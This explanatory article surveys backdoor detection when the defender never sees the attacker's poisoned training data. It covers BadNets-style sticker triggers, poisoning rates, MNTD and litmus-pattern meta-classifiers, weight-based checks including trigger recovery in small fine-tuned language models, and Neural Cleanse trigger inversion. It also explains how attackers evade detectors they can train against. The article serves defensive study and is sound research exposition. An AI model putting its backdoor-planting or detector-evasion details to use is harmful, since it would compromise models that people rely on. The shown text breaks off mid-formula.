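# Separate training data for attacker and defender in backdoor detection

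## Backdoors, the two parties, and what is kept separate

A backdoor in a machine-learning model, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker chooses the trigger and inserts the backdoor, usually by altering some of the training examples. The defender tries to determine whether the model has a backdoor. Researchers have studied this problem under many different assumptions about what the defender can examine. In the separate-data setting, the attacker trains the model on one dataset. The defender receives the finished model but has only other examples and never sees the altered ones.

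### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took 8,612 images of US traffic signs and an ordinary object-detection network, which finds the signs in a photograph and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant the backdoor they copied images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and the altered copies together. The resulting network was right on 89.3% of clean images, against 90.0% for a network that they had trained honestly. It read 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again.)

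The averages don't show the changes for individual types of sign. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. Someone might have noticed this by comparing the network with an honest one, but a user who already had an honest network would have little reason to use the backdoored one.

The altered images are the poisoned data, and the poisoning rate is their share of the training set. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers most often use rates of 1% and 5%. If an attacker adds altered copies of a tenth of the images and keeps the originals, the rate is about 9% rather than 10%, because the training set has grown.

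Two numbers describe how well an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(x+\Delta)=\phi(y)\}|}{|D|}$$

where $f$ is the model, $D$ a set of test examples, $x+\Delta$ an input with the trigger added, and $\phi(y)$ the label that the attacker wants for an input whose true label is $y$. If the attacker always wants the same label, this formula also counts inputs that had that label to begin with. Some papers leave those out. With ten equally common classes and an accurate model, a trigger that does nothing at all would score about 10% under the formula and about zero under the stricter count. For attacks that nearly always succeed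 the difference hardly matters.

Both numbers are about a single model. Judging a detector takes a collection of models, some with backdoors and some without, and the usual measure is ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). Suppose the detector gives each model $f$ a suspicion score $s(f)$. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr[s(f_b)>s(f_c)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(f_b)=s(f_c)]$$

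for a randomly chosen backdoored model $f_b$ and a randomly chosen clean model $f_c$. Three backdoored and four clean models make twelve pairs, and a detector that ranks nine of them correctly, with no ties, has an AUC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The measure does not depend on where one draws the line between "suspicious" and "fine", which makes it handy for comparing detectors. A buyer with one model to accept or reject still has to draw that line somewhere.

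### Dataset, input or model

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sorts detection by whether the defender inspects a training dataset, a single input, or a finished model.

Someone who inspects a dataset wants to know whether it contains poisoned examples and, if so, which ones. The defender in *SCR* (2026) is typical. This defender has the entire suspect dataset, controls the training, and has a small set of labelled images known to be clean, but does not know whether any poisoning took place, at what rate, or with what trigger. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) describes one common method, which is to train a network on the suspect data and look at the vectors that its second-to-last layer produces for each class. The vectors for stickered stop signs labelled "speed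 limit" should lie some distance from those for real speed-limit signs. Detection may be hard, but the defender has any poisoned examples throughout.

Defenders can inspect inputs once the model is in use. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), the defender runs a third party's model and must flag triggered images as they arrive. It has no training dataset, only some publicly available images. The defender in *ODPure* (2026) also has no training data, clean or poisoned, and can only query the model. Neither defender sees a poisoned training example, but both encounter the trigger when the attacker uses it. Popovic and colleagues object that this is too late for a safety-critical system.

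The defender has only the finished model, without the poisoned examples, and must judge it before anyone has used the trigger. The separate-data setting belongs to this task. Xiang and colleagues write that information about a backdoor is "only *latently* available in the learned DNN weights" (a DNN is a deep neural network). The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists trigger reconstruction and model inspection as separate classes of defence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but both start from a trained model.

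Inspecting the model has a clear advantage over inspecting the dataset because it does not assume that a poisoned dataset exists. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that an attacker can also write a backdoor directly into a model's weights or architecture, in which case a search through the training data would find nothing. Inspecting the model is also a popular approach. Abad and colleagues put nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed in the class that acts after training, although that class also includes some input filters and methods for repairing models.

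### Models that somebody else trained

Defenders usually lack the training data because somebody else trained the model. In one scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, a user sends a trainer a description of the network, gets back the trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a held-out validation set reaches an agreed level. The trainer is the attacker, and the user cannot see the poisoned examples. The attacker does not have the validation set, but this hardly hinders the attacker, since a backdoored model that does well on clean images in general will also do well on the user's.

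In the other version, the user downloads a model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. Reese and colleagues, whose report closes the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, give much the same reason for concentrating on finished models. They say that organisations get models from vendors and open repositories, or build on someone else's pre-trained model, and often can see little or none of the original data. Xiang and colleagues add the examples of a phone app user, who will never see the data used to train the app's classifier, and the owner of an old system whose training data have been lost.

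Such a defender does have a clean reference set, a small collection of trusted examples. Xiang and colleagues explicitly distinguish this set from the clean part of the training set, using the example of two databases of dog breeds, one used to train the classifier and the other available to the defender. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the rest of the usual setting, in which the defender does not know whether there was an attack or what the trigger looks like, has no access to the training set, and has no clean classifier for the same task, but can collect a small clean sample that covers every class.

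It matters that the defender's sample is small, because a defender with plenty of data could train a replacement and discard the suspect model. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, clean models reached 39% accuracy when trained on the defender's sample and 61% when trained on the attacker's much larger share.

The reference set may also come from the attacker. In the scenario of Popovic and colleagues, the attacker ships the model with a few clean samples for validation. A buyer can look through a handful of images for stickers, but the attacker still picked them, so a detector that needs a representative sample would be relying on the attacker to supply one.

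### Four things that can be separate

The phrase "no access to the training data" can be accurate in two papers that tested quite different situations, because at least four things can differ between the attacker's side and the defender's.

The most obvious way to separate the two parties' data is to give them different examples, which can come from the same collection. Xu and colleagues, for instance, randomly assign 50% of a training set to the attacker and 2% to the defender. Not all work separates the data even this much. Abad and colleagues note that many defences assume access to clean training data. They consider this unrealistic for models that circulate in public repositories, and suggest samples from the same distribution as a more plausible substitute.

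Giving the defender a sample from the same distribution is still a generous assumption, since a real buyer's images will come from other cameras and other places. Xu and colleagues also tested a defender who had handwritten digits from USPS, while the attacker's models were trained on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they picked ten classes by hand from another image collection to match the original labels. In both tests the images come from a new source, but the classes stay roughly the same. *ArcGen* (2025) otherwise assumes that the defender's data resemble the attacker's, but it includes a test with a larger change of distribution, in which the defender's ten classes do not overlap at all with those of the target model (the one under inspection). Gu and colleagues had a user retrain a backdoored US traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs, which differed from the attacker's data in both country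 and sign categories. The backdoor still did damage. The sticker lowered the retrained model's accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop of only 2.5 points for an honestly trained model.

The attack settings can also be kept separate. These include the trigger, the label it should produce, the poisoning rate and other training choices. They matter most for detectors that learn from examples of backdoored models, because the defender has to make those examples by guessing what an attacker would do. Xu and colleagues made sure that no exact setting from the attacker's models was reused in the defender's, but both sides drew from similar families of attack. On images, for instance, the patches were small squares at random positions. Avoiding exact repeats is a mild form of separation. They also tested a stronger form, using apple-shaped and heart-shaped triggers from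 outside the family and attacks that alter a model's weights without poisoning its original training set.

The models themselves are the last thing to keep separate. A defender may train shadow models, some with backdoors and some without, to learn what a backdoored model looks like. A sound experiment then tests the detector on target models that were not used to build it. The target models may or may not share the shadow models' architecture. In one experiment with six architectures, Xu and colleagues always left the target's architecture out of the detector's training. Detectors that learn nothing from other models can still benefit from access to them. Wang and colleagues observe that even a few clean classifiers would help a defender set a threshold for the detection score, which is one reason they don't allow the defender any.

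These four can vary independently. A researcher might train a thousand shadow models with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, then test the detector on a thousand new models built from other images but with the same trigger. The examples and models are separate, but the attack settings are identical, so a high AUC would mainly show that the detector can recognise this one attack again. Another researcher might let the defender use the attacker's clean images but hide everything about the trigger. The data would be less separate than in the first case, but the defender's problem would quite possibly be harder.

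The table sets out who normally holds what, by type of inspection.

| | Attacker | Defender inspecting a dataset | Defender inspecting inputs | Defender inspecting a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training examples | yes | yes, mixed in with clean ones | no | no |
| Inputs carrying the trigger | can make them at will | only as training examples | yes, once the attacker strikes | no |
| Knowledge of trigger and target label | yes | no | no | no |
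| Clean reference set | has other data | often | sometimes | usually, and small |
| The trained model | if the attacker did the training | trains it | yes, or queries only | yes, or queries only |

### What the defender may still know

A defender without the training data still knows something about the classifier, and often a lot. Someone who buys a traffic-sign classifier knows at least its task and the classes it can output. Xiang and colleagues give the defender full access to the classifier. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) does the same, and its defender has the network's structure and weights as well as an independent clean set, but too little data or computing power to train a new classifier. Popovic and colleagues let the defender see only the classifier's inputs and outputs. All three defenders lack the training set, but only the first two can compute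 how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the input, so the third can't use whole classes of method.

Papers define "white-box" access differently. Xu and colleagues use the term for knowledge of the model's structure and parameters. Abad and colleagues also require access to the training data, so under their definition a defender who has the weights but not the data is "gray-box" rather than "white-box".

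Defenders also differ in how much data they have. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), the defender has a few harmless images and statistics on how often each kind of object occurs in the training data. The paper assumes these statistics are available because model publishers often document such things without releasing the data. The defender in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) has no examples. It knows only the network's architecture and the input and output dimensions of the head, the network's final part, and it can send queries to the head and read the scores that come back.

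## Detectors trained on the defender's own backdoored models

A defender who never sees the attacker's poisoned examples can still make some. The defender invents a trigger, adds it to part of the clean reference set, changes the labels and trains a small model on the result. Repeating this a few thousand times with a new trigger each time, and training clean models for comparison, produces a labelled collection of shadow models. The defender uses these to train a meta-classifier, which takes a model as input and returns a backdoor score. The standard example is Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), by Xu and colleagues. It relies on a guess that the defender's backdoors, in weak models trained on little data, have something in common with the attacker's.

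### A thousand images against twenty-five thousand

Xu and colleagues give the attacker 50% of the training set and the defender 2%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the attacker gets 25,000 and the defender 1,000, or about 100 per class. They report that the two sets do not overlap, which leaves 24,000 images unused. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, the attacker gets 30,000 and the defender 1,200.

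The paper's introduction describes the defender's set as "2% of the size used to train the Trojaned model", which for CIFAR-10 would be 500 images. The experimental section instead gives the defender 1,000 images, which is 4% of the 25,000 used to train that model. The released code matches the experimental section. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran it for *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and list the proportions as 0.02 and 0.5 of the training set. A comparison based on the introduction would therefore give the defender half the data that MNTD had.

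The proportions alone don't guarantee that the two samples are disjoint. If they were drawn independently at random at these sizes, about half of the defender's thousand images would also be in the attacker's set, so a researcher who adapts the code for a new experiment should check the overlap.

### Inventing the attacks

The defender has to poison the thousand images in many different ways, since the real trigger could be anything. Xu and colleagues describe an attack setting with one formula. If $x$ is a clean input, the triggered version $x'$ and its new label $y'$ are

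$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big), \qquad y' = y_t$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, so it sets the trigger's shape and position. The pattern $t$ holds the trigger's pixel values, $\alpha$ is its transparency, and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. If a pixel with value 0.2 lies under a trigger pixel with value 0.9, an opaque trigger ($\alpha=0$) changes it to 0.9. With $\alpha=0.9$, it becomes $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2=0.27$, a change few people would notice.

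In the main experiments on images, the attacker's trigger is either an opaque square, two to five pixels on a side, at a random position, or a pattern blended into the entire image with a transparency between 0.8 and 0.95. The defender uses a wider mixture. A fifth of the defender's triggers cover the whole image and are as faint as the attacker's. The rest are small squares, of which a quarter are opaque and the others have a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. These proportions imply that about 40% of the defender's backdoored models (some 800 of 2,048) use the attacker's two kinds of trigger, and about 60% use translucent squares that the attacker never uses.

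Both sides also draw a number $p$ between 5% and 50% and add altered copies of that share of their images to the originals. A defender with 1,000 images therefore trains on 1,050 to 1,500 images, and the poisoning rate ranges from just under 5% to 33%.

The rule against reusing the attacker's exact settings makes little difference for images, because each pixel of a trigger is a random value between 0 and 1 and the same square would almost never occur twice. The rule matters more for text, where the trigger is one or two random words.

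### Ten queries for every model

The defender now trains 2,048 backdoored shadow models and 2,048 clean ones. The clean models all train on the same thousand images and differ only in their random starting weights. Training takes about 12 seconds per model on one graphics card, or around 14 hours in total.

The next step turns each model into a list of numbers of fixed length. The defender feeds the same $k$ inputs, called queries, to every shadow model $f_i$ and strings the outputs together:

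$$\mathcal{R}_i(X) = \big[\,f_i(x_1)\,\|\,f_i(x_2)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,f_i(x_k)\,\big]$$

where $X=\{x_1,\dots,x_k\}$ is the set of queries. Xu and colleagues use ten queries, so a model with ten classes becomes a list of 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a network with two layers and parameters $\theta$, reads this list and returns a score.

Randomly chosen queries are a poor choice because backdoored and clean models give much the same output on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore tune the queries together with the meta-classifier:

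$$\min_{X,\,\theta}\ \sum_{i} L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta),\,b_i\big)$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if shadow model $i$ has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and $L$ is the usual loss for a binary classifier. The queries start as random noise. At each step, the defender calculates how a small change to each pixel of each query would affect the loss, then adjusts the pixels to reduce it. This calculation runs backwards through the shadow models and needs their weights, which the defender has because it trained them. Leaving out the tuning lowers AUC by up to 30 percentage points.

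To judge a target model, the defender submits the ten finished queries and obtains the score from the outputs. This takes less than three milliseconds and doesn't require the target's weights. Text requires more access because a word can't be adjusted by a small amount. For movie reviews, Xu and colleagues instead tune the numerical vectors into which the network first converts its words, so the defender must be able to insert such vectors into the target.

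### How well it worked

The targets for each dataset were 256 clean models and 256 backdoored models per trigger type, all trained on the attacker's half. The table gives the clean accuracy of the shadow models and the targets, and the AUC of MNTD and of a simpler variant trained only on clean shadow models.

| Task | Shadow accuracy | Target accuracy | MNTD, small trigger | MNTD, blended trigger | Clean-only, small trigger | Clean-only, blended trigger |
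|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 98% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | ≤0.50 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 39% | 61% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | 66% | 83% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Electricity meters* | 80% | 96% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Movie reviews | 73% | 75% | 0.89 | – | ≤0.50 | – |

*For the meter data, where one class is much more common, the first two columns give the classifier's own AUC instead of its accuracy.

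The clean-only variant is attractive because the defender doesn't have to guess what an attacker would do. It learns what clean shadow models output and flags any model whose outputs differ. It works on the meter data but does no better than guessing on movie reviews and blended digits. Xu and colleagues don't explain the failures. One likely cause is that a clean target also differs from the clean shadow models, since it was trained on 25 times as much data. A detector trained without any backdoored models can't tell this difference from one caused by a backdoor.

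Xu and colleagues also tested the full method on attacks outside the defender's mixture. Apple-shaped triggers, which cover many more pixels than a five-by-five square, gave AUCs of 0.97 on digits and 0.89 on photographs, and heart-shaped ones gave 0.99 and 0.94. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger makes the model label each class as the next one, rather than giving every input the same label. No shadow model behaved like this, yet the AUC was at least 0.98 on all three datasets where the attack worked. For backdoors added to an already trained model, the AUCs were 1.00 on digits and 0.99 on photographs. For backdoors that stay dormant until the buyer adapts the model to a new task, they were 0.99 and 0.93.

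Detection was less accurate on architectures the detector had not been trained on. Xu and colleagues tested this with six architectures, using pictures of cats and dogs and giving the defender 10% of the training set. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, depending on which architecture they held back. Each AUC comes from only 16 clean and 16 backdoored targets, so the differences between architectures could easily be due to chance. The paper reports 640 shadow models, although 64 for each of the five remaining architectures makes 320. Both numbers are far below the 4,096 used in the main experiments, and more shadow models might have helped.

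Changing the source of the defender's data had mixed effects. The AUC stayed at 0.99 or above when digits came from USPS instead of MNIST. When lookalike classes replaced CIFAR-10's, it fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for small triggers and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended ones. The small loss for blended triggers is impressive because the lookalikes were only roughly similar, with rockets replacing aeroplanes and camels replacing horses. But the substitute collections are also bigger than the defender's usual share. USPS has 7,291 training digits, against 1,200 from MNIST, so a defender who used them all would have had less similar data but more of it.

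### Why bad classifiers make good examples

A shadow model that classifies only 39% of its photographs correctly can still help train a detector for a model that classifies 61% correctly, because only the shadow model's response to the trigger matters for training, and the trigger is much easier to learn than the classes. Photographs of cats differ in pose, colour and background, whereas the trigger is the same few pixels every time and always goes with the same label. When Qiu and colleagues reran the code, the backdoored CIFAR-10 shadow models had an average clean accuracy of 38% and an attack success rate of 82%.

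The tuned queries fit this account. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues found that they emphasise small local patterns and don't resemble digits, whereas the queries of the clean-only variant look more like ordinary digits. A network trained to give one small patch an outsized influence on its output will probably respond too strongly to other small patches too, which would explain how a detector can identify a backdoor even if it wasn't trained on that trigger.

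Using AUC also helps, because it compares targets only with other targets. If extra data raises the scores of all targets, clean and backdoored, by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC don't change.

### A score that rises with training

A buyer with only one model to judge can't rank it against others and must use a threshold, which the gap between shadow models and targets makes much less accurate. Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of the shadow models used to train the meta-classifier, as a defender could in practice. Accuracy on the targets was between 49.8% and 52.5%, where guessing gives 50%. For one of the MNIST meta-classifiers, the threshold was −4.69 but the median target scored 15.70, so nearly every target was flagged as backdoored. The original code instead used the median of the test models' own scores, which requires a batch of targets and makes sense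 only if half of them have backdoors.

Qiu and colleagues then changed how long the targets trained. In the original settings, the shadow models make 100 passes over 1,000 images and the targets make 4 passes over 25,000, both in batches of 100. Excluding the poisoned copies, both get exactly 1,000 weight updates. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 targets for 8 passes and left the backdoored ones at 4, the AUC for small triggers dropped from 0.96 to 0.50. They conclude that the meta-classifier gives high scores to well-trained models, with or without a backdoor.

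The way the defender makes the examples may contribute to this. The altered copies are added to the originals, so a backdoored shadow model trained for the same number of passes as a clean one gets 5% to 50% more updates. A meta-classifier could get some evidence of a backdoor just by measuring the amount of training.

Training the clean targets for twice as long as the backdoored ones may have biased the test, but Qiu and colleagues have a second experiment that avoids this problem. They trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored models with a larger architecture, VGG-11, for 50 passes each, and the AUC was 0.43. (When they gave the clean models 100 passes, it fell to 0.13, meaning that the clean models nearly always looked more suspicious than the backdoored ones.) The detector failed even though its data overlapped with the targets', which were trained on the whole CIFAR-10 training set, including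 the defender's thousand images. Because the experiment changes the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training together, it can't show which of them caused the failure. Xu and colleagues had better results on unfamiliar architectures when the shadow models came from several others. A natural fix would be to vary the length of training among the shadow models too, as they already vary the trigger.

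Still, the criticism limits what the good results on unseen attacks show. Those tests varied the trigger or the attack method, but the clean models used for comparison came from the same standard training recipe. The results support the claim that MNTD can handle an unfamiliar backdoor, but not that it can handle a vendor's unfamiliar training habits, which a buyer will encounter with every model, clean or backdoored.

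Qiu and colleagues also object to the training time. They point out that 14 hours of shadow training is far more than the hour or so it takes to train a good ResNet-50, a much larger network, and that the user might as well train a model from scratch. But a defender with 1,000 photographs can't train a good classifier in any number of hours, which is why the defender is buying one. The training time is still a problem because the shadow models serve only one task, and in practice often only one architecture. Including MNTD as a comparison in *Model X-ray* (2024) took 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored shadow models for each of four combinations of dataset and architecture, or 8,192 in total. The method is hard to justify for someone buying a single model, but a marketplace that inspects hundreds of traffic-sign classifiers could spread the training time over all of them. Xu and colleagues also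 found that even 128 models of each kind gave good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues report that an attacker who has a copy of the detector can train a backdoor that evades the plain version more than 99% of the time, so they also developed a randomised version.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

In the same year, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues developed a very similar detector in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019). They too optimise a handful of input images together with a classifier that takes the models' outputs as input. Their classifier is simpler, and they keep the images smooth by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also switch off random parts of the example models during training, hoping to make the images work on a wider range of networks.

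Kolouri and colleagues drew 20 triggers by hand and used ten for the models that train the detector and the other ten for the models that test it. For traffic signs and for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, they also used different pairs of classes, so if a training model's backdoor made it misclassify one sign as another, no test model's backdoor made the same switch. This separates attack settings more strictly than MNTD's main experiments do. But they don't describe dividing the images between attacker and defender. The models that train the detector were about as accurate as those that test it, so the experiments don't show whether a defender with a small sample could have produced the training models.

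With ten patterns, the AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 or 0.96 on traffic signs depending on the architecture, and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet. Most of this performance came from optimising the patterns. On CIFAR-10, five patterns of random noise gave an AUC of 0.68, while five optimised ones gave 0.99. MNIST was easy enough that a single noise image reached 0.94, so high scores there are weak evidence that a detector is good.

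Detection was worse when the triggers used to optimise the patterns differed in size from the attacker's. On traffic signs, patterns that Kolouri and colleagues optimised on seven-by-seven triggers detected five-by-five ones with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80, compared with about 0.9 when the sizes matched. Patterns optimised on one type of architecture also worked on another, though less well, and Kolouri and colleagues advise using the same type where possible. As with MNTD, an attacker with full access to the patterns and the classifier could evade detection.

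Kolouri and colleagues write that their method doesn't need the training data. This is true of testing a model, which takes ten queries and no images. But somebody first had to train up to a thousand clean models and as many backdoored ones, which takes a full dataset that a typical buyer lacks. The method makes more sense if a well-equipped organisation does the training once and hands out the patterns.

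### Reading the weights directly

MNTD and litmus patterns use only a model's outputs. A defender who has the model's file can compute features from its weights without querying it, then train a meta-classifier on those features. Inspecting the target this way requires no images from the task, but the defender usually still needs labelled example models, as with MNTD.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the order of the weights in the file but not the function the network computes. An attacker can shuffle neurons without affecting the network's behavior, so a detector that reads weights should give the same score whatever their order. The simpler of two ways to do this is to use summaries that ignore order, such as a histogram of the weights in each layer. The other is to feed in the raw weights and build the meta-classifier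 so that order can't affect its score.

Reese and colleagues explain the harder way with a small example, which comes from the team at SRI International, a research institute that took part in TrojAI. Take a function of three numbers and write it as a polynomial up to the second order. In general it has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the single terms and nine for the products. If swapping the inputs must not change the result, most of these have to be equal. Write $S$ for the sum of the inputs and $Q$ for the sum of their squares. The function then reduces to

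$$f = k_0 + k_1 S + k_2 S^2 + k_3 Q$$

with only four free coefficients, $k_0$ to $k_3$. For $N$ inputs the unrestricted version needs $N^2+N+1$ coefficients and the symmetric one still needs four. With a thousand inputs that is about a million against four. The saving is important for a detector that has to learn from a limited number of example models, since every coefficient it doesn't need is one that it can't fit to accidents of the examples.

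The team tried both methods on TrojAI's test rounds, each of which used models for a different task. Histograms of the weights and of each layer's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches its inputs) gave an AUC of 0.98 on agents trained to move through a simple game world, 0.88 on object detectors, 0.77 on older, smaller language models, 0.68 on image classifiers and 0.67 on models for a PDF security task. Using raw weights raised the AUC on the PDF models to 0.80, but those models had only a few small layers. For ten layers of a thousand by a thousand weights, the intermediate results did not fit in a graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so the team could not use raw weights on the larger models.

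Looking back over the programme, Reese and colleagues find that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models for which the defender has a reference set of other models. Its effectiveness "degrade[s] significantly" on large and complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. A histogram probably has this trouble because a few thousand noticeably changed weights may show up among a hundred thousand but will be too few to notice among a hundred million. The SRI team's figures don't isolate the effect of model size, since their rounds also differ in task and type of attack. In the later rounds, which had bigger models, trigger inversion was more successful. It searches for an input change that makes the model produce one chosen output, and it takes much more computing.

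The TrojAI organisers gave the teams labelled models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* releases such collections to the public. One from December 2024 contains models that predict whether a piece of code will survive for a month in its repository, and a known percentage of them have backdoors. Defenders who use these collections don't have to train shadow models, but the collection has to match the models under inspection. Reese and colleagues found that a detector for one domain, such as images, often fails in another, such as language, and that the teams had to do a lot of work each time the domain changed.

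Some weight-based methods reportedly need no data. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports a quick check that, on more than 650 models of varied architecture, caught 98% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged under 4% of the clean ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how common backdoors are. If 100 of the 10,000 models on a marketplace were backdoored, a detector with those error rates would flag 98 of them and up to 396 clean models.

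The newest method of this kind also removes the need for labelled examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computes a fixed statistic from the weights of a fine-tuned language model (one trained further for a particular purpose). Without running the model, the method ranks the entire vocabulary and proposes one token, a word or piece of a word, as part of the trigger phrase. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate belonged to the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before building the test triggers, so the method could not have been tuned to them. This separates attack settings more cleanly than most meta-classifiers can.

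The two models in this test, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't yet contradict what TrojAI found about large models. An attacker can also train a model with a penalty on the statistic. In eight models trained this way, the trigger's token no longer ranked first overall, but in each it still ranked first at some individual location in the weights.

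## Finding the trigger with clean data, shifted data or none

In trigger inversion, the defender searches for a small change to the input that makes the model under inspection give the same answer whatever the image shows. This requires no collection of example models. A classifier with a sticker backdoor has at least one such change, the attacker's sticker. The defender tests candidate changes on images from the clean reference set. Some methods use these images to decide whether the model has a backdoor (detection), and others use them to alter the model until the trigger stops working (removal). Good results at one task don't imply good results at the other, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

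### One search for every label

The best-known version comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. Suppose the defender has a classifier $f$ and a set $X$ of clean images, and wants to know whether some trigger leads to the label $y$. The search adjusts a trigger's mask $m$ and pattern $t$, which work as in MNTD except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y,\ f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot t)\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

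The first term, an ordinary classification loss, is small when the model classifies the altered images as $y$. The second adds up the mask's values to give its L1 norm, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. An opaque four-by-four square has a norm of 16, and so does an eight-by-eight square at quarter strength. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes each replaced pixel. Without this penalty, the search could replace every image with a picture of a speed-limit sign, which would succeed on any model, whether or not it had a backdoor.

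The defender lowers this expression in small steps, much as MNTD tunes its queries, but here the defender needs the weights of the inspected model. Wang and colleagues also adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the model assigns the chosen label to more than 99% of the images. They then repeat the search for every other label.

In models poisoned with a white square, the search recovered a patch in the right place. The mask had a norm of 12.0 for handwritten digits and 14.7 for traffic signs, against 16 for the real trigger in both cases. In two face-recognition models backdoored by another method, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons, the recovered patches were in the wrong place and had norms six to eleven times smaller than those of the real triggers. The search finds the smallest patch that sets off the backdoor, which need not be the attacker's trigger.

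This is good enough for detection, but it can be a problem for removal. Wang and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons in a late layer of one of these face models, choosing those that responded most to the recovered patch. The patch's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

Searching every label is slow when there are many. It took 5.2 hours for a face model with 1,283 labels. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the 100 most suspicious labels and a random 100 for comparison. K-Arm, a later method that Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI report, works on one label at a time and keeps choosing the label whose mask is small or shrinking fast. This reduces scanning time by 62% to 99%.

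### An outlier among the labels

The defender now has one mask per label and has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Suppose that ten searches give norms of 14, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 95 and 101. The median is 79. The distances from the median are 65, 17, 9, 4, 1, 1, 5, 9, 16 and 22, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 9. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index for each label:

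$$\text{index}=\frac{|\text{norm}-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. The smallest mask has an index of $65/13.3=4.9$, and the next smallest has an index of 1.3. Neural Cleanse flags any label with an index above 2 and a norm below the median, so it flags only the label with the smallest mask.

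In the experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. Wang and colleagues ran the main searches on the training set, which a defender in the separate-data setting doesn't have. When they repeated the searches with half of the test images, the backdoored models were again above 3 and the clean ones below 2.

They write that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. Qiu and colleagues restate this as a 95% probability that the model is backdoored, which doesn't follow. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the norms were normally distributed and independent, a clean model with ten labels would have a 21% chance of at least one false flag, and one with 1,283 labels would have about 29 false flags on average. The clean models in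 the experiments had fewer false flags than this, but in the backdoored model with 1,283 labels, the test flagged 23 clean labels along with the infected one.

### Searching pair by pair

Xiang and colleagues were among the first to state the separate-data setting explicitly, and they designed a detector for it. They rule out labelled example models as well as the training set, because they consider it unrealistic for a defender to have either. Their search also differs from Neural Cleanse, since it treats every pair of classes separately. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, it looks for the smallest perturbation $v$ that moves most of the source images:

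$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+v)=t\big]\ \ge\ \pi$$

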